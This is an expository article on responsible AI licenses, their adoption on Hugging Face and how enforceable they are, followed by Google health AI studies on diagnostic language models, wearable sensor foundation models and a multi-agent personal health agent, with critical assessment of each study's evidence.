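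McDuff and colleagues interviewed four people who had released AI projects under responsible AI licenses. One said that licensing was outside their team's expertise and would have taken resources they did not have. Another had avoided modifying an open-source license because nobody would be able to tell the versions apart. The complaints are sensible, but four interviews are very few, and developers who had considered such a license and rejected it would have been at least as informative.

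The study recommended "standardized customization", in which every license would share a core of familiar terms and developers would add others from a common list to suit their model. One roboticist interviewed wanted to forbid physical destruction, which matters less for a chatbot. But if everyone wrote their own terms, users would struggle to know what they had agreed to. A developer who combined models under several RAILs would probably have to obey the strictest set of restrictions.

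The initiative built a website, the RAIL License Generator, for creating these licenses. A developer chooses a type of license and says whether it covers a model, source code or an application. The generator inserts 10 mandatory clauses and offers 15 optional ones. Each license has its own identification number so software can look up its restrictions later. McDuff told VentureBeat that the process takes minutes once a developer knows which clauses to include, and that it gives ethical principles "legal teeth".

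These licenses were easy to misunderstand even at launch. A garbled sentence in the initiative's announcement made it seem that a plain RAIL did not include behavioral-use clauses, and VentureBeat repeated the mistake. The RAIL Initiative's *RAIL license generator frontend* has the correct wording.

### More licenses, but a smaller share

A year later the team repeated its count in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025). Hugging Face now had 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a license. The paper reports that RAILs cover 12.1% of models and open-source licenses 61.5%. It does not give the denominator, but both figures must be shares of the licensed models, because 61.5% of 1.7 million is over a million, far more than the number with a license. The RAIL numbers for 2025 in the table are calculated on that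 basis.

| | January 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a license | 174,163 | almost 650,000 |
| Models under a RAIL | 41,700 | about 79,000 |
| RAIL share of licensed models | 24.0% | 12.1% |

The number of models with a RAIL nearly doubled between the two counts, consistent with the increasing adoption reported in the paper's abstract. But the number of licensed models on Hugging Face grew almost fourfold, so the RAIL share halved. Of the roughly 476,000 licensed models gained between the counts, only about 8% had a RAIL.

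The two studies may also define the category differently. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues said they would not distinguish RAILs from other licenses with behavioral-use clauses. If they counted that way, the 2024 figure should include Llama 2, which raises it to 26% and makes the fall slightly steeper. Open-source licenses did not take all of the lost share. Apache and MIT alone already had 55.6% in 2024, so open source gained at most six points. The rest went to other licenses, some of which may restrict use too.

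The most likely explanation is that people began building on different models. Models derived from Stable Diffusion raised the early count. By 2025, several popular families of language models, including Alibaba's Qwen and models from the French company Mistral, had open-source licenses.

Some developers have changed their minds about behavioral-use clauses. The Chinese company DeepSeek put them on its V3 model but released R1, its next well-known model, under the MIT license, which has none. The Allen Institute for AI removed the restrictions from Dolma, a collection of training text, which allowed it to release the models trained on Dolma under the Apache license. Stable Diffusion moved to an open-source license and then back to a RAIL. McDuff and colleagues take these reversals as a sign that developers care about how people use their models but are unsure about clauses that lack a standard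 form and that no court has tested.

Between March 2024 and May 2025, people used the generator to make only 308 licenses, not counting obvious tests. The most popular type was the research-only license, which is not an OpenRAIL. About half of the users changed the selection of clauses, which supports the case for customization, though the other half kept the default selection. The users included the makers of a computer-vision project on salmon and of a neural network for camera PPG.

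Standardization has moved slowly. Contractor presented a draft standard, IEEE P2840, at the 2020 symposium, but the engineering body IEEE had only recently published a standard when the 2025 paper came out. McDuff and colleagues hope the published standard will make licenses more alike. Many already overlap. For example, the BigScience, Meta Llama and Google Gemma licenses all prohibit harassment, but in different words.

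### Objections

Open-source developers object on principle. The first freedom of free software is to run a program for any purpose, and the standard definition of open source forbids discrimination against any field of activity. A license that bans predictive policing meets neither condition, however good the reasons for the ban. The initiative concedes in its FAQ, in capital letters, that these are not open-source licenses. It still calls OpenRAILs "open" because they allow any use outside their restrictions, including commercial use. McDuff and colleagues say they want behavioral-use clauses to be optional.

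That answers the charge of mislabeling, but restrictions also have practical drawbacks. The GPL, a major open-source license, forbids adding restrictions to code it covers, so developers cannot put that code under a RAIL. Company lawyers have to read every unfamiliar license before engineers can use the work. It is also unclear who gets to decide what is irresponsible. Contractor and colleagues acknowledge that people who refuse the terms lose the benefits of the technology, and that licenses may entrench existing power. They suggest letting the people whose data went into a system vote on its license. This would be fairer, but licenses would lose much of the speed that made them attractive.

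Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that terms restricting the use of AI may be unenforceable, partly because it is doubtful that copyright covers a model's weights, the numbers that a computer arrives at during training. A copyright license is permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal, so if nobody owns the weights, nobody needs permission to copy them. The RAIL Initiative said in an early version of its *FAQ* that its source-code licenses get their force from copyright law. That is reasonable for code that a person has written, but most RAILs now cover models.

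A developer could still sue for breach of contract, as Contractor and colleagues point out. But a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who gets the weights from a third party may not have agreed to it. The clauses that pass restrictions on to later users are therefore most at risk of being unenforceable if a copyright claim fails.

McDuff's main reply is that the licenses act as a deterrent. He told VentureBeat that the risk of violating a license is simply too high for a company such as Google or Microsoft. This is plausible, since large companies employ lawyers and may obey a clause without waiting to see whether a court would enforce it. *Responsible AI licences*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, points out that people intent on evil will ignore the terms, and concludes that regulation will have to follow. Deterrence still has some value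 against careless or opportunistic companies, like the insurer with the fitness app.

Even a sound license is of little use to a developer who never learns of a breach. In 2022 Contractor and colleagues recognized that an independent developer could hardly enforce a license against a large corporation, so they proposed public lists of violations and lawyers who would work for free. They also noted that enforcement is easier when a developer runs the model on its own servers, because it can cut off an offender's access. Such a developer has less need of a license, however, because it has not handed over the model.

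In a 2025 paper mainly about this problem, McDuff and colleagues wrote that tools for tracking whether people obey the licenses are "severely lacking". Code scanners can detect that a product contains a certain model, but they are much worse at detecting what the product does with it. Researchers are working on fingerprints that identify a model and watermarks that mark its output, either of which would help the mayor trace the recording. Another approach, which would not depend on catching violators, is to train a model to fail at forbidden tasks.

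Tracking probably could not go much further without monitoring users. A tool that reported what people did with a downloaded model would need their consent, as emotion recognition does under McDuff's guidelines. The 2025 paper calls for better tools but does not explain how they would protect users' privacy.

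## Health AI at Google: diagnosis, wearable sensors and personal health agents

At Google, McDuff's research moved from taking measurements to interpreting them. The main projects are a language model that suggests diagnoses, a series of foundation models for smartwatch data, and a personal health agent. Each paper has at least 18 authors, so author order gives only a rough idea of who did what.

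### Suggesting diagnoses

A differential diagnosis is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, ordered from most to least likely. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues tested whether a language model could write such a list or help doctors write one. McDuff is the first of four equal contributors to the study, which Nature published in 2025. The team further trained PaLM 2, a Google language model of the time, on medical questions, medical conversations and summaries of patient records.

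The test used 302 case reports that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2013 and 2023. The reports come from conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital, where an expert hears a patient's history and early test results and reasons toward a diagnosis that pathology has confirmed. Two doctors, from a group of 20 in internal medicine, read each case with the answer removed. Both first listed possible diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using search engines and medical references, while the other could also use the model.

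| | Correct diagnosis in the top ten | Correct diagnosis ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors unaided | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Doctors with search | 44.4% | 24.3% |
| Doctors with the model | 51.7% | 25.2% |
| Model alone | 59.1% | 29.2% |

Doctors using the model ranked the right diagnosis first only slightly more often than doctors using search. The model helped more with including the right diagnosis lower on the list, which may be partly because the lists were longer. Doctors listed an average of 6.4 conditions unaided, 6.9 with search and 7.6 with the model, which was itself instructed to list ten. A longer list is more likely to include the right diagnosis, and that can still help a patient because doctors are unlikely to test for a disease they haven't thought of.

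The table may understate the benefit in another respect, because the search group started with better lists. Before any help, 37% of its lists earned the top score for including the correct diagnosis, compared with 29% in the model group. Doctors using the model added the correct diagnosis to 73 lists that had lacked it, and those using search added it to 37. The model did better alone than with a doctor, presumably because the doctors sometimes discarded a correct suggestion.

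The published cases could have been in the model's training data. McDuff and colleagues looked for matching passages of 512 characters and found them for 51 cases, none from 2022 or later. The model alone still listed the right diagnosis in its top ten for 55.4% of the 65 newer cases, so memorization probably explains little of the result.

The bigger problem is that the journal chooses these cases because they are hard, and its reports summarize them with enough clues for a specialist to reach the answer. A patient arrives at a clinic without such a summary, and much of the doctor's skill lies in deciding what to ask and which tests to order. One participant found the model most helpful in simpler cases with telltale signs, and said that in complex ones it drew conclusions from isolated symptoms. McDuff and colleagues say their results do not show that doctors should use the model for typical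 cases.

In *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent*, Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2025) later tested the diagnostic system on common complaints. They rebuilt it on a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, and gave it 1,511 people's own descriptions of their symptoms. The diagnosis the person reported receiving was among the system's top ten suggestions about 81% of the time, and first 41% of the time. These results are much better than those on the journal cases, though the newer model may account for part of the difference, and another Gemini model graded the answers.

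### Learning by filling in hidden readings

Smartwatches collect enormous amounts of data, but very little of it is labeled. A watch may record a person's pulse for a year without anyone noting whether that person has high blood pressure. In *Scaling Wearable Foundation Models* (2024), Narayanswamy, Liu and colleagues, with McDuff as last author, set out to learn from the unlabeled data.

Their Large Sensor Model (LSM) takes in five hours of data from a Fitbit or Pixel Watch. The data form a grid of 7,800 numbers, with 26 signals recorded over 300 minutes. The signals cover heart rate, movement, skin temperature, sweat and altitude. The watch measures the pulse by PPG, as McDuff's camera systems do, but with a sensor against the skin. During training, the software hides small patches that together cover 80% of the grid, and the model predicts what was in them. To predict a hidden heart rate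 from the surrounding step counts, it has to learn how exercise affects the pulse. Developers can then adapt the trained model to a specific task using far fewer labeled examples.

Language models improve in a fairly predictable way as developers add data and computing power. Narayanswamy and colleagues found a similar pattern for sensor data, which they described with the curve

L = aC^b + c

Here L is the average error on the hidden readings, C is the amount of computation used in training, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks by the same proportion every time C doubles. c is the error that would remain however much computation the team used.

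The paper's headline figure is 40 million hours of data from more than 165,000 people, but the models in its main comparisons were trained on only 6.6 million hours. Adding data beyond about 10 million hours brought little further improvement, and the number of hours seemed to matter more than the number of people.

For gaps of between ten minutes and two hours, LSM's average error was 16% to 23% smaller than the error from drawing a straight line across the gap. After further training on labeled examples, LSM identified which of eight kinds of exercise someone was doing 68.5% of the time, compared with 53.2% for the same kind of network trained on the labeled examples alone. Three other ways of learning from unlabeled data reached between 62.5% and 67.3%, so most of this gain came from using unlabeled data rather than from LSM's particular method.

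### Real gaps in the data

LSM could not process missing readings, so the team filled the gaps before training, mostly with straight lines. As a result, LSM learned partly from values that no sensor had measured. This is a serious flaw in a model meant for watches. *LSM-2* (Xu, Narayanswamy and colleagues, 2025) used 1.6 million day-long records from 60,440 people, none of them complete. On average, 49% of a day's readings were missing because sensors switch off to save power, people take their watches off, and software discards implausible values. McDuff and Xin Liu share last authorship of the paper.

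LSM-2 leaves the gaps as they are. During training, the software hides more readings, and the model represents real and artificial gaps with the same marker. Only the artificial gaps count toward the training error, because only their true values are known. These gaps imitate the ways real data go missing. Some cover scattered patches, some cover every signal for a stretch of time (as when the watch is off the wrist), and some cover one signal for the whole day.

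This greatly improved the reconstruction of missing data. With two of the 26 signals missing, the error was 77% lower than LSM's. The health predictions improved much less. The AUC for identifying people who reported high blood pressure rose from 0.739 to 0.754, and for anxiety from 0.743 to 0.758, while predictions of age became slightly worse. However, LSM-2 was less affected when a sensor failed. Removing the PPG data cut its score for high blood pressure by 6%, compared with 11% for LSM.

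A conventional network recognized 20 kinds of exercise with 72% accuracy, compared with 47% for LSM-2. That network learned from about 100,000 labeled examples, while Xu and colleagues had added only a very simple classifier to LSM-2. Still, the result suggests that a foundation model is most useful where labels are scarce, as they usually are for illnesses.

### One question through the personal health agent

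Heydari and colleagues built a personal health agent meant to help people work out what to do about a prediction from their watch. McDuff is the second-to-last author and one of three credited with equal leadership.

The team studied 1,370 health questions from sources including Google Search, Gemini and the Fitbit forum, and concluded that answering them took three kinds of skill. It built an agent for each. The data science agent analyzes the user's records, the domain expert agent looks up medical knowledge and applies it to the user, and the health coach agent discusses goals and obstacles. An orchestrator divides the work among them. All four run on Gemini models.

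In the paper's example, a user asks what their biggest sleep problem is and how to improve it. The orchestrator is instructed to send requests to identify areas for improvement to the health coach, with the other two agents in support. It rewrites the question for each agent. The data science agent plans the analysis, writes the code and runs it on the user's data. The domain expert compares the results with published guidance. The coach combines their findings into a reply and checks the reply for questions that the user's data could already answer. Afterwards, the orchestrator records the user's goals and preferences for later in the conversation.

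The reply says that the user sleeps long enough, but that only about 12.7% of their sleep is deep sleep, below a recommended 20% to 25%. It also says that their "readiness" score averages 48.9, when 70 or more would be ideal, and that the two are probably related. Before giving advice, it asks about the user's habits, starting with their usual bedtime and wake-up time.

This last question is an odd choice for a showcase, because the watch records both times and the instructions for the coach's final check list this exact question as an example of what not to ask.

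Calculation errors are a more important weakness, because a user reading a fluent paragraph about deep sleep is unlikely to notice that a percentage is wrong. In a separate test, the data science agent's code passed 75.5% of the checks that human data scientists had written, and 79.0% after the agent was allowed to correct it. The unaided Gemini model passed 58.4% on its first attempt.

To test the whole system, Heydari and colleagues took data from 50 participants in a metabolic health study and wrote a background story for each. A Gemini model then simulated the user in conversations with the agent and with two simpler systems. One was a single agent that did everything, and the other had all three specialists answer every question separately and then merged their answers. Twenty users of wearable devices and five experts read the transcripts without knowing which system had produced them.

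| | Ranked best by users | Ranked best by experts | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal health agent | 49.1% | 80.0% | 205 seconds |
| Three agents answering separately | 24.6% | 15.6% | 244 seconds |
| Single agent | 26.3% | 4.4% | 36 seconds |

The rankings reflect the quality of the responses. Experts had a much stronger preference than users, possibly because they saw faults in the advice that users missed. The five experts worked in fitness, nutrition and sports, and none took part as a doctor. But five physicians rated health summaries by the domain expert agent alone, and strongly preferred them to summaries by plain Gemini.

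Nobody in the main test was asking about their own health or had to wait for an answer. Real users might be less keen on the system because it takes more than three minutes to reply, while a single agent takes about half a minute. The study also did not follow anyone over time, so it does not show whether the advice would help people sleep better.

### Has it reached a product?

Heydari and colleagues state that the agent is a research concept, not a product in development or available to the public. They say its development was not tied to any current or planned product.

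The research was nonetheless close to Google's business. From October 2024 to February 2025, some Fitbit users opted in to Insights Explorer, an experiment that let them ask a prototype chatbot health questions. Their questions and 555 survey responses helped determine what the personal health agent should do. The people whose data trained LSM had also agreed to let Google use that data to develop new health products and services. Any real product would need separate clinical safety and regulatory reviews, according to the paper. Several of the AI licenses McDuff has studied also restrict medical advice from AI systems.

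### The 2026 work

In 2026 the two lines of research were not well connected. *Wearable Foundation Models Should Go Beyond Static Encoders* (2026) criticized the sensor models for mostly just making predictions, and health agents, including this one, for making little use of them.

Two months later, a Google team combined them in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026). McDuff again shares last authorship with Liu. The team trained a model called SensorFM on data from five million people. This time they increased the model's size along with the amount of data, and performance was still improving at the largest size they tried. They tested SensorFM on 35 tasks, such as identifying people with depression or high blood pressure, using data from 13,985 other people. It beat models built on hand-designed measurements in 34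 of the tasks.

In a harder comparison, SensorFM beat a model that used only basic facts about a person, such as age and sex, on 24 of 30 tasks. Watch data was never likely to help much with some of the other six, because doctors calculate certain heart-disease risk scores partly from age and sex.

The team also had language models write and test more than 30,000 programs for turning SensorFM's output into health predictions. The best of these outperformed a simple standard method on 28 of the 35 tasks.

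Finally, the researchers gave SensorFM's predictions to a personal health agent and had it write summaries for 31 real people. Four clinicians rated these summaries higher, including on safety, than ones written from ordinary watch data alone, and about as high as ones written from the people's actual health information. These ratings do not fully support Narayanswamy and colleagues' conclusion that the predictions are comparable to the truth when an agent uses them as context. A summary based on a wrong prediction can be just as relevant, personal and well argued as one based on a correct prediction. The researchers also found no significant difference between the summaries written from predictions and those written from actual health information, which is weaker than finding that they are equivalent.

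Also in 2026, Nature published a study on predicting insulin resistance from wearables and routine blood tests, on which McDuff is the third author.

### False answers and harmful ones

A language model can also present false information as fact, which researchers call hallucination or confabulation. In a pilot study, the diagnosis team found that the model could make up laboratory values or scans when doctors asked about ones that were not in the case report. The team warned the doctors not to ask such questions, which is reasonable in an experiment but would not prevent patients at home from asking them.

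McDuff has worked on this problem with researchers at MIT, his old university. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) examines it across medicine. The first author, Yubin Kim, the last author, Cynthia Breazeal, and co-author Hae Won Park are all from MIT. McDuff is 21st of 25 authors, so the study is not primarily his. Kim also worked on the personal health agent while at Google.

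McDuff also co-authored *InvThink* (2025), which tries to prevent harmful answers by having a model list possible harms before it answers and then look for a response that avoids them. The researchers trained Qwen-3-8B, a fairly small open model, to do this, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The trained model was the safest of the versions they compared. Safety training can make a model less capable, but this one reasoned about as accurately as the original.

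Larger models sometimes did worse when the researchers told them to consider up to 11 possible failures, perhaps because the warnings contradicted one another. The researchers also acknowledged that the method's benefit might come simply from giving the model more structure and more text to reason with. Imagining harms also might not catch a miscalculated sleep percentage, because the wrong number would not look dangerous.

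### Who can check the results?

None of the studies described here shows that these systems improve anyone's health. The diagnosis study used written cases, the health agent was tested with simulated users, and many of SensorFM's labels were self-reported conditions. Narayanswamy and colleagues say SensorFM's predictions are for screening and tracking, and should not replace a clinical diagnosis. They also warn that the model may not work as well on other brands of watch, or for people unlike those who buy Google's.

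Google was also largely evaluating its own work. Alphabet, its parent company, funded the diagnosis study, and all the authors were employees who might own its stock. The researchers took sensible precautions, such as assigning doctors at random and having outside specialists judge the lists. The comparison with OpenAI's GPT-4 was weaker because it used 70 cases and relied on another Google model, Med-PaLM 2, to grade the answers. In the paper's list of contributions, the researchers say Google's model was better both at ranking the right diagnosis first and at including it in the top ten, but in the results section they claim an advantage only for lists of two or more.

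Outsiders cannot easily repeat the wearable studies, because Google has not released the data. It has good reason not to, since the LSM team removed names and other identifying details but said that some of the data streams could not be fully anonymized. The health agent adds another risk because it writes and runs code on a person's medical records. Heydari and colleagues recommend running that code in isolation, without network access. *A Task-Oriented Multi-Agent Framework for Complex Wearable Health Analysis* (2026) describes a newer system, HiMe, that emphasizes privacy and lets people host it themselves, so the company does not need to hold their records.

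The LSM team suggested using the model to generate realistic artificial data that Google could share freely with researchers, much as McDuff had done with artificial faces in SCAMPS. The data could help researchers build new models, but they couldn't use it to test Google's model independently because it would reproduce that model's errors.
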